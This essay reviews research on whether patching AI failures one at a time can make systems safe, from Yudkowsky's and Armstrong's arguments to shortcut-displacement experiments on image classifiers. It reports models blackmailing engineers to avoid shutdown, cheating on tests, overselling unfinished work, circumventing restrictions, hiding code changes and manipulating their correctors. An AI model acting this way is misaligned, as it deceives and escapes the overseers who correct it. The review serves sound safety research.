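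Pessimists about patching can still expect it to work in the near term. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often oversold unfinished work and sometimes cheated on very difficult tasks. The author sees about a 70 per cent chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they will almost disappear. But the author thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

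According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano similarly expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A fall in the rate of known failures over those generations would therefore not refute this kind of pessimism, which makes it hard to test before patching stops being enough, if it ever does.

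### From classifiers to AI development

Yudkowsky and Wentworth make their arguments without mentioning the whac-a-mole experiments. Anyone who wants to get from those experiments to the pessimists' conclusion needs premises roughly like these:

1. Training a classifier to ignore one shortcut often makes it rely more on another that the patch does not cover. *The experiments test this directly.*
2. This happens for a general reason: the patch blocks one way of getting a high score, but training still favours high scores, and other ways of getting them remain. *The experiments give this partial support.*
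3. Policies trained on reward, and people looking for jailbreaks, respond to a block in the same way and have far more alternatives than a model that sorts pictures of cars. *The experiments do not test this.*
4. Developers will patch failures one at a time as they notice them, and each patch will leave many alternatives uncovered. *The experiments show some effects of working this way, but not whether developers will do so.*
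5. More capable systems will find alternatives faster than developers can patch them, or will cause a failure that developers cannot see in time or cannot undo. *The experiments do not test this.*
6. Therefore, patching one failure at a time will not reach an acceptable end state.

The UrbanCars runs with labels for one cue are good evidence that displacement happens. They also fit the general explanation, because the displacement disappeared once the methods had labels for both cues. But JTT and EIIL guess the shortcut from early mistakes, so their results are weak evidence about what happens when a developer patches a failure after identifying it correctly.

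UrbanCars is also a poor test of whether new failures appear faster than they can be fixed. It has only two planted shortcuts, so there is nothing left to patch after two steps, and it is more like tic-tac-toe than the rich setting Yudkowsky has in mind. ImageNet is richer, but most of the displacement there was tiny. The experiments therefore support the claim that patching one shortcut can increase reliance on another much better than they support the conclusion that patching AI proxies one at a time will fail. That conclusion depends mainly on what happens as systems become more capable.

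### Replies to the argument

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky, in the comments on Arbital, that a system built to maximise something, with an ad hoc penalty for bad solutions, looks doomed. He thought people were unlikely to build one for that reason. He read the argument as a case against giving an AI an explicitly defined goal to maximise, and suggested that researchers who dismiss the problem may expect advanced systems to work differently.

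Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will pick the best option they can find in a rich setting. He expected they would. Christiano's alternative was an agent that does what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such an agent would turn out to maximise in the same way once someone worked out the design in more detail.

Training practice has since come closer than Christiano expected to the design he called doomed. For example, Beam's developers gave detected hacks zero reward, which is an ad hoc penalty added to a score and carries the risk of undetected hacks that worries Hu and colleagues. But a penalty during training works somewhat differently from the one in Yudkowsky's story. It changes what the model learns to do, and the trained model may or may not go on to search for behavior that escapes the penalty.

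The argument also leaves open how harmful X′ will be. In the happiness story, advertising heroin is bad but arguably less bad than injecting people by force, so the patches had achieved something before the AI moved on to altering brains. Yudkowsky's comparison with the law has the same gap. He observes that when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, people often switch to a very similar one that is barely legal. But the substitute may do less damage than the original, so a law can be worthwhile even if people keep finding ways around it.

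Another reply is that correction could be continual instead of coming in separate patches. The post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to let users' feedback keep adjusting an AI's reward function to identify and correct misalignment, but argues that the plan won't work. Continual adjustment would at least shorten the delay between a failure and its correction, which matters if new options keep appearing as a system improves. But it still depends on users noticing the problem, and it could reward a system for hiding the problem while keeping them satisfied.

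## The case that patches add up

The programmers in Yudkowsky's story write a new ban for every bad plan, and the AI learns nothing from the bans it already has. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a system could instead treat patches as examples and work out what they have in common. If this works, a few patches could prevent many failures that nobody has seen yet.

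### Learning a rule from patches

Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its developers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and soon they have separate rules for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. A robot that could infer the purpose of these rules would stop breaking vases altogether. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light.

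In a harder version, the patches are "don't break vases", "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk". From these, the system should infer that it mustn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether enough patches would let a system infer most of the other patches people want, and whether it might learn "manipulate the human" instead. Every patch comes from a person who objected to something, so a rule about avoiding objections fits the examples as well as a rule about avoiding harm, and a system could avoid objections by manipulating people.

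In the comments, a reader called tristanm was hopeful because training tends to find simple rules first, and rules that generalise tend to be simpler than rules that memorise particular cases. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a network would need extra work to learn the loophole. Another commenter replied that this helps only if the unwanted rule is the more complex one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" will often be the simplest rule that fits the data. An AI that learns this rule has a reason to take control of the button.

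The classifier experiments support the reply, because networks trained on UrbanCars learned the background before the car. A preference for easy rules can therefore lead to a shortcut as readily as to the general rule behind a set of patches.

Armstrong later said he no longer really agreed with the post, but he also developed the idea further. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he proposed that an AI should treat a patch as information. The AI would read "avoid X" as "people are telling me to avoid X", which is evidence about what else they might care about.

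In the example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for each turn and 100 points for running over a baby. With only these penalties, it spares the baby and crushes the vases. A better robot has learned from labelled examples that people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as a baby, so it can weigh a detour against the risk of crushing something unfamiliar. Its best route on that grid takes nine turns and runs over two unfamiliar objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

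The robot can also correct for people's overconfidence. Suppose they first estimate that they value one in twelve objects, then raise this to one in nine and one in six, although in hindsight they would value one in three. The robot adjusts for these repeated underestimates by using one in three, so it takes a route that risks only one object. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how an AI would discover a harm that people had left out completely, if the omission made it certain that the harm didn't matter. Armstrong conceded that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped.

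### An experiment with blackmail

The closest test of learning from patches comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this, measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

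| Extra training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 29 | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right choice, in dilemmas very like the test, removed only about a third of the bad behaviour, which is discouraging for the simplest version of Armstrong's idea. Examples that explained the choice worked much better, and the advice data worked just as well with far less text. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model had to apply a principle to a different kind of situation. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour.

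Training on cases that closely resemble the test can also hide a problem. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call this sort of patch risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

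### Outweighing the flaws that remain

A patch can also succeed while leaving other flaws in place. A hypothetical classifier might add up points for and against "cow", with 3 points for the right shape, 2 against if there is no grass, and 2 against if there is no ear tag. It would miss an untagged cow on a beach, which scores −1. If a patch removes the weight on grass, the same cow scores +1 and the classifier gets it right, even though it still uses ear tags. The whac-a-mole effect could then increase the weight on ear tags, but the classifier would miss the cow again only if that weight rose above 3.

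Similarly, accuracy on the hardest pictures in UrbanCars rose in all eight runs that used labels for one cue. In simple mathematical models, covering only some of the shortcuts can also be enough.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, applies similar reasoning to language models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argues that some forces in a complex training process will always push a model in a misaligned direction, so he wants the forces pushing the other way to be strong enough to leave a buffer. He says this work still needs to be done.

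The remaining cues are least reliable as a buffer when someone is looking for inputs on which they all mislead. The patched classifier may do well on ordinary photographs but fail on one that an attacker has picked for its misleading cues. A policy that searches for reward could find similar cases without an attacker.

### Concepts learned from human text

Many optimists now think language models learn the concepts relevant to human values from human writing, before developers start correcting them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved* that these models understand human values "fairly innately". If so, a patch only needs to pick out the right concept, and its labelled examples don't have to teach the model something as complicated as human values, which Yudkowsky doubted they could do.

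Armstrong made a related argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Suppose an AI gets high reward for videos of happy people and low reward for videos of sad ones. The unwanted rule "make videos of happy people" fits best. But for an AI with a good model of the world, "make people happy" fits nearly as well, and it is much easier to fit than a rule about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers can exclude the first rule, the next one may be close to what they want, whereas in Yudkowsky's story the next candidate is another bad plan. Armstrong called his view a strong belief that he had not proved, and thought experiments would be needed to determine how well the approach works.

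Human writing also contains many bad examples. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model was reverting to what it had learned from text about AIs, much of it science fiction. To counter this, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

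Training a model to show some of the behaviours it associates with a concept can also produce others. Hubinger cites an experiment in which researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model about a kind of AI that panders to reward models. They then trained it to show some of the traits in the documents, and it acquired the others without further training. Good traits might spread in the same way, which would let developers train the ones they can check and get others as a result. But the traits that spread in the experiment were bad, so a mistaken patch could also do more damage than its developers expected.

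None of this guarantees that a model will act on what it understands. A model may recognize that a user wants working code and still cheat on the tests if cheating earns more reward. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in this way.

### Better tests and tools

Fixing a failure can give developers a new test for it, and sometimes a better way to find others. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a detailed example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time.

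The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is a good result for known failures, but replaying old incidents provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour.

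Other tools search for failures that nobody has listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look through ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations. In one, it kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. More capable models were better at spotting such problems, so detection could improve along with the systems that need checking. But because the method starts from users' reactions, it would probably miss an answer that was wrong in a way the user liked.

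Since the blackmail rate fell, Anthropic has found other problems, including agents that altered records or hid a code change, so the earlier fixes didn't cover everything. These findings don't establish that the fixes caused these problems, because the same behaviours may have existed before. Developers can now measure these specific failures, which is how optimists expect progress to happen.

### Developers' experience in 2025 and 2026

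Several researchers at AI companies think correcting observed failures has worked so far. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was getting nervous earlier in 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying and gaming tests. *Alignment is not solved* describes the test results that changed his mind. Anthropic uses one AI to try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another to judge the results. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned in September 2025 than its predecessors had been in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time.

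Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions are very effective. Some new training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because of how Sonnet 4.5 behaved outside the dilemmas it had trained on. The broader audits are more convincing. Leike thinks little of the improvement in them comes from models recognising the test. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed data that had made the model more suspicious of tests, and the final version was less suspicious and less misaligned.

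The other common reason for optimism is that AI has improved gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. The company therefore tries to make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and it uses several layers of defence so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. Garriga-Alonso goes further and argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

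When OpenAI published its statement of this policy in March 2025, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, objected that it favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Releasing models to learn from their use is much less attractive if the first serious failure does lasting harm.

Even the optimists at these companies expect the work to get harder. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models do. Hubinger expects developers to manage failures that are easy to detect, but not necessarily those of a system whose work is too complex for people to check. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have grown more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising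 stakes. He credits some of the progress to using models to monitor other models, which works because they don't yet scheme or collude much. If they started to, it would be hard to measure how aligned they were.

Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could build it through small improvements to current models, adapting the safeguards as they go. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people may have to solve some of the hard problems first. Barak doubts that current models are aligned well enough to take over the work, and warns that companies will keep using AI for riskier tasks in the meantime.

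### What optimists would have to show

The key test of learning from patches is whether training against some kinds of failure reduces other kinds that the patches never mention. The advice experiment is a promising start, but it tested a limited range of behaviour. Researchers would also have to rule out Armstrong's worry that the model has learned to manipulate the people correcting it. A fall in complaints wouldn't be enough, because successful manipulation would also reduce complaints.

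The argument about outweighing flaws needs evidence that any growth in the remaining shortcuts stays smaller than the margin the patches create. This has to be true in the worst conditions, including against determined attackers and in policies strongly optimized for reward, not just on average.

For concepts from human text to make patches add up, models must act on those concepts even when a different action would earn more reward. Correct answers to questions about ethics are evidence only that a model has the concepts.

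Better tests and tools would have to find serious failures early enough for people to repair the damage, and keep doing so as models become harder to understand. Over many rounds, new failures should become rarer or milder even though people search at least as hard. Otherwise, a falling count might only mean that the remaining failures are harder to find.

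## When removing one shortcut helps and when it hurts

After a patch, a classifier still labels a picture correctly if the remaining misleading cues weigh less than all the cues that point to the right answer. Alavi turns this condition into a rule for models with any number of shortcuts. The rule explains how a single patch can improve a model's worst case and still cause new errors.

### A linear model with several shortcuts

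The model assigns each picture one of two equally common labels, such as "urban" or "country" for a car. Each picture contains one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these cues points to one of the labels. In training, every cue points to the correct label more than half the time. Even the core feature can be wrong, because some cars are hard to make out.

Alavi assumes that, among cars of the same type, cues are right or wrong independently of one another. Each cue then multiplies the odds of the label it points to. A background that matches the car in 95 per cent of training pictures multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the best linear model adds up one fixed weight per cue. That weight is the cue's salience, s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training pictures in which the cue is right. Salience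 is about 2.9 for a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time, 2.2 at 90 per cent and zero at 50 per cent.

The developer covers a shortcut by editing every training picture so that the cue indicates either class at random, for instance by swapping in backgrounds without regard to the car, and then retraining the model. The background is now right only half the time, so its salience is zero, while the other cues' saliences stay the same.

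For a picture whose core feature is clear, the margin M is:

M = core salience + salience of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − salience of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

The model classifies the picture correctly if M is above zero. Alavi proves the same rule for a second case, in which the training data contain no exceptions to the core feature or the uncovered shortcuts, and training continues until the two labels are as far apart as possible. Salience then depends on how prominent a feature is in the input (its squared size), not on how often it predicts the correct label.

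The margin is lowest when every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label. It then equals the core salience minus the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes its salience from that total, so the lowest margin always rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall.

Other groups lose margin if the newly covered shortcut agreed with their label. The drop exactly equals that shortcut's salience, so the model starts misclassifying any group whose margin was positive but no larger than that. A misleading shortcut then causes more errors, even though its weight hasn't increased, because the patch has removed the influence of a shortcut that offset it.

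### A worked example

Suppose the core feature has a salience of 2, the background 3 and the object beside the car 1.5. Under the logarithmic formula, these cues would be right in about 88, 95 and 82 per cent of training pictures. The table gives the margin for each combination of cues.

| Shortcuts covered | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
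| None | +6.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| Object | +5 | −1 | +5 | −1 |
| Background | +3.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Before any patch, the model fails only where both cues mislead. Where only the background misleads, the core and the object together outweigh it by 3.5 to 3. Covering the object leaves only the core to counter the background, so the margin falls from +0.5 to −1. Where both cues mislead, the margin improves from −2.5 to −1, but the answer is still wrong. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero, and the model now fails on two combinations instead of one.

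Covering the background first makes every combination correct, because the core (2) outweighs the object (1.5) on its own. A developer who covers the object first can get the same result by then covering the background, but the first patch will seem to have backfired. The order makes no difference to the final model if the developer eventually covers both shortcuts, but it matters if they might stop early or judge each patch by its immediate effect.

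In this example, making the model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. "Correct" applies to pictures in which the core feature is clear, but the core feature points to the wrong answer in about 12 per cent of training pictures. The unpatched model would be right on about 97 per cent of ordinary pictures. Covering the background lowers this to 88 per cent, because the core feature then always decides the answer. Covering the object as well would not change the accuracy.

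### When a remaining shortcut gains weight

In the example, the background causes new errors without becoming more salient. Khani and Liang (2020) had earlier identified another way that removing a shortcut can do harm, in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and assumed that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

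Their simplest case with two shortcuts has a single training example. Both shortcuts and the only core feature present have the value 1, and the target is 2. Any three weights that add up to 2 fit this example, and the smallest are 2/3 each. If the developer deletes one shortcut, the smallest weights become 1 for the core feature and 1 for the remaining shortcut. The remaining shortcut's weight rises by half, so a misleading value there causes a larger error. But the core feature's weight also rises by half, and the total weight on shortcuts falls from 4/3 to 1.

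Khani and Liang looked for the same effect in photographs of celebrities. Small networks predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as extra cues. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent for people with earrings but no lipstick, the group that the earrings cue misleads most. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.9 to 83.5 per cent. The direction fits the theory, but the effect is much smaller than the displacement that Li and colleagues found when they used labels for one cue.

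Removing the earrings cue as well had larger effects, and they fit the voting account:

| Group | Accuracy with earrings cue (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings, no lipstick | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick, no earrings | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Neither | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Everyone | 83.5 | 82.5 |

The network improved where earrings had misled it and got worse where they had helped. Khani and Liang trace the loss in overall accuracy to a shortage of training data. Only 1,000 labelled pictures leave much about the core features unseen, and a shortcut can happen to make up for the missing information. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, removing a shortcut reduced overall accuracy less as the training set grew.

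They also prove that removing a shortcut can raise or lower the error even when the shortcut is equally common with every label. Which happens depends on how the core features vary in training and in use.

### Covering only some of the shortcuts

In Alavi's model, every combination of cues produces the right answer if the core salience is greater than the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. A developer can achieve this with the fewest patches by covering shortcuts from strongest to weakest until the total salience of the rest is less than the core salience. With a core salience of 2 and shortcuts of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.3, one patch is enough, because the three remaining shortcuts add up to 1.8. With the same core salience and ten shortcuts of 0.5 each, the developer has to cover seven.

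This supports optimism about patching, because developers don't have to find every weak cue. That optimism is less justified if a model relies on many small cues, because no single patch then makes much difference and developers may not think the next one is worth the effort.

Zheng and Makar had already shown in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022) that removing only some shortcuts can be enough, but for a different reason. Their example is a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training records also include the camera type, the patient's sex and other medical details, many of which correlate with the diagnosis. Only some of them directly affect the photograph. For instance, camera quality does, but a high-sugar diet probably affects it only by causing the disease.

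Under Zheng and Makar's assumptions, developers need only break the link between the diagnosis and the details that directly affect the picture, for example by reweighting the records until men and women are equally likely to have the disease. Zheng and Makar find those details with two statistical tests. They first drop any detail that is unrelated to the diagnosis once the other details are known. Of the rest, they keep each detail that the picture still carries information about once the diagnosis and the other details are known.

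Zheng and Makar leave alone only details that there is no separate reason for the model to use. Alavi's result allows a model to keep using real shortcuts, as long as the core features outweigh them. This makes it more useful for judging an incomplete series of patches, but also more fragile, because the guarantee no longer holds if the remaining shortcuts become stronger or the core features become harder to detect.

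### Tests on images

Alavi tested the rule on 8,000 training pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Each picture had four added shortcuts: a black or white patch in the corner, a red or blue tint, a coloured border and faint stripes. Each shortcut matched the animal in 95 per cent of the training pictures. After standard training, a network scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test pictures but 0.0 per cent on its worst combination of cues. Swapping the cat for a dog while leaving the shortcuts in place almost never changed the network's answer.

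Alavi then trained networks with every possible combination of shortcuts covered. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1 per cent with one shortcut covered, 0.7 with two, 6.3 with three and 70.9 with all four. The rule predicts this pattern when each shortcut outweighs the core, because any one left uncovered is enough to decide the answer. The 70.9 per cent is close to the most the network could achieve, since it got only about 73 per cent of ordinary pictures right from the animal alone.

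Worst-group accuracy barely improved until the last patch, but the network's average margin on its worst group rose at each of the 32 possible steps from one selection of patches to a larger one. Worst-group accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in two of those steps, but by less than a percentage point each time and from a level near zero.

Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the correct answer and another, uncovered shortcut was misleading. Of the statistically significant changes across all groups, 97.6 per cent went in the predicted direction.

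Once a developer has covered every misleading cue in a group, covering another cue was predicted to make no difference to that group. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. In some pictures, the network couldn't tell a cat from a dog without a helpful shortcut.

Methods that reweight existing pictures did much worse, even with labels for all the cues. Group DRO reached 34.4 per cent in the worst group and DFR reached 43.6. With four independent shortcuts, all four mislead at once in about one picture in 160,000, so a training set of 8,000 will usually contain no such picture to reweight. Editing pictures can create the missing combinations.

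For a more realistic test, Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. The background matched the type of bird in 95 per cent of training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90 per cent. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Shortcuts covered | Accuracy where only the background misleads (%) | Accuracy where only the watermark misleads (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
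|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Each single patch lowered accuracy on images where only the other shortcut was misleading, by 3.8 points for the watermark patch and 5.7 for the background patch, but raised accuracy in the worst group by far more. Covering the background, the stronger shortcut, helped more than covering the watermark. With both covered, ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 98.5 per cent, because the network could recognise the birds well without the shortcuts.

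The results on photographs support the rule's predictions about the direction of effects better than its predictions about their size. In Alavi's measurements, the bird's average salience was greater than that of the background and watermark combined, so under the rule every group should have been classified correctly from the start. The errors came from individual pictures in which the bird was unusually hard to classify or a shortcut was unusually prominent.

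The measurements also leave it unclear how often the remaining shortcut gains weight. In the ResNet-50, the watermark's salience rose from 2.6 to 3.3 after the background patch. But in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, it fell from 5.6 to 4.9 when Alavi applied the same patch and retrained only the last layer. CLIP's accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading still dropped, from 96.2 to 89.5 per cent. The saliences are only roughly comparable because their scale varies between training runs, but the CLIP result is consistent with the idea that removing a shortcut that pointed to the right answer can cause errors even if the remaining shortcut gains no weight.

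### Shortcuts outside the coverage

Patching several shortcuts might teach a network to use the core feature in general, which would also protect it against unpatched shortcuts. Alavi tested this by adding four more marks to the cat and dog pictures and covering only the original four. When only uncovered marks were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7 to 47.3 per cent. Of the 15 combinations of misleading marks, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The other four had a single misleading mark, which the three remaining helpful marks could still outweigh.

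The protection therefore did not transfer to the other four marks. The edits made the first four useless for predicting the label, but the others still predicted it 95 per cent of the time, so nothing in the edits pushed the network to rely on the animal instead. Transfer is harder here than in the setting Armstrong had in mind, because a classifier trained on labels cannot treat a patch as evidence about what else people would object to. The result is evidence against automatic transfer, but not against transfer in systems that can work out the purpose of a patch.

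Developers can instead search for the shortcuts that remain. Alavi's PEEL procedure applies each candidate edit to held-out pictures and measures how much it affects the model. It adds the influential edits to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the search until no candidate affects the model more than a harmless change such as flipping the picture.

The results depended heavily on how it measured the reaction. An early version counted how often an edit changed the model's answer. With eight shortcuts, it detected none in three of five runs and stopped, leaving worst-group accuracy at zero. The model relied on the shortcuts so heavily that when the test altered one, the other seven could keep the answer the same.

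Such a test can miss a serious problem. Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 1, so the answer stays the same and both shortcuts look harmless. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which makes the answer wrong.

The later version of PEEL measures the change in the margin, which is how close the model comes to failing. It found all eight shortcuts in every run, and worst-group accuracy rose to 71.2 per cent. A developer who counts failures one at a time can therefore miss every shortcut, even when measuring the margin could reveal them all.

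Repeating the search also matters, because removing some shortcuts can make a network rely on another, which is the whac-a-mole effect. In one run with four shortcuts, randomising the stripes changed the original network's margin by only 0.08. After PEEL had covered the other three shortcuts, the same edit changed the margin by 2.97. Another round of the search found the stripes, and worst-group accuracy then rose from 0.8 to 65.3 per cent.

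PEEL can test only the edits that someone proposes. Alavi therefore had AI models compare the pictures that were hardest for a classifier with those it classified most confidently, and suggest what differed. Using these suggestions, Alavi found both shortcuts in the bird pictures and both in UrbanCars. In one run, the watermark turned up only after the background no longer masked it. On a language task, however, choosing edits this way did no better than training on every available kind of rewrite.

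### Faulty patches

An edit is supposed to change the shortcut and leave the core feature alone. If it turns a cat into a dog but keeps the label "cat", the network learns to rely less on the animal than it should, and relatively more on shortcuts the edits don't cover.

In the worked example, the core is right in 88.1 per cent of training pictures and the object in 81.8 per cent. With only the background covered, the model is safe as long as the core stays more reliable than the object. According to Alavi's formula, this holds until about 8 per cent of the edits are faulty. With both shortcuts covered, the core has no competitor and the limit rises to 50 per cent, so incomplete coverage leaves less room for mistakes in the patches.

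The limit can be far lower if training forces the model to fit every example. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The faulty example contradicted the core feature, while the uncovered shortcuts agreed with every label, so the model could fit every example only by following the shortcuts. This result depends on having shortcuts that match every training label. A penalty on large weights also made the model more tolerant of faulty edits.

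Faulty edits also sharply reduced accuracy on the bird pictures. When Alavi covered only the background shortcut and 5 per cent of the edits pasted in a bird of the wrong type, worst-group accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for the same patch without mistakes and 66.5 per cent with no patch. With both shortcuts covered, the same error rate lowered worst-group accuracy only from 98.2 to 96.8 per cent. At a 20 per cent error rate, however, the network with both shortcuts covered classified every bird as a landbird.

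With the background covered, the formula's limit of 10 per cent was too high, because it assumed equal numbers of waterbirds and other birds, and only 21 per cent were waterbirds. A correction that Alavi derived after seeing the results lowered the limit to 3 per cent. Part of the training method, a penalty for answering differently after an edit, also made the results worse. The penalty is sensible when an edit changes only the background, but when an edit changes the bird, it trains the network to ignore that change. With both shortcuts covered and 10 per cent of edits faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 per cent with the penalty and 96.9 per cent without it.

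Checking a sample of edits prevented most of the harm. PEEL inspected 50 edits of each type and rejected the bird swaps every time. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2 per cent with the check and 85.6 per cent without it. But the inspection was always right because the experimenter had made the composite pictures and knew which edits were faulty. Outside an experiment, a person or another model would have to judge the edits and could make mistakes.

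A model can be unreliable for checking edits to images. Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change a classifier's answers, and used CLIP to check that the animal was still recognisable. In a small case of reward hacking, the network learned to paint over most of the image in the cat and dog pictures with stripes and textures. CLIP accepted 79 per cent of the edits that had altered the animal in those pictures, and 92 per cent in the bird pictures.

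Patches can also fail by doing too little. On UrbanCars, exact swaps of backgrounds and objects raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0 to about 94 per cent, but edits by an image generator raised it only to 72.0 per cent. The edits rarely damaged the car, but many left the background type unchanged, so the shortcut still predicted the label.

### What the model assumes

The theorem's worst-case guarantee applies only to a fixed list of shortcuts, and an unlisted shortcut could make the true worst case much lower. The guarantee also assumes that each edit fully randomises its cue and leaves the label correct. CutMix does neither, so the theorem is consistent with CutMix worsening the worst case on UrbanCars.

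Another assumption is that the model retrains on edited pictures alone. If a shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time and the developer edits only half the pictures, it is still right in 70 per cent of them, and its salience falls from 2.2 to about 0.85 instead of zero. In simulations with half the data edited, only 35 per cent of the predicted losses in other groups occurred, but the patches were also weaker. In the cat and dog pictures, covering all four shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.3 per cent when half the pictures were edited, compared with 70.9 when all were. The difference was small in the bird pictures.

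Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Fire hydrants and alleys tend to appear together in real photographs, even among cars of one type, so the two cues carry some of the same information. Removing one cue may therefore lead a model to put more weight on the other, much as in Khani and Liang's regression.

In the worked example, covering the background removes 3 points of misleading weight from the worst group. If the core stayed at 2, the object's salience would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 4.5 before that group's margin fell below its level without the patch. But a rise to just over 2 would make the model fail whenever the object misled. A patch can therefore still improve the worst case after the remaining shortcuts have grown considerably, but much less growth is needed to make one patch insufficient.

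The stripes became important in one run, which shows that saliences can change when a deep network retrains. But the stripes had been in the pictures from the beginning and could have been detected by a test. Alavi's model has no mechanism for creating new shortcuts in response to a patch.

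## Whether evidence from classifiers carries over to systems that search

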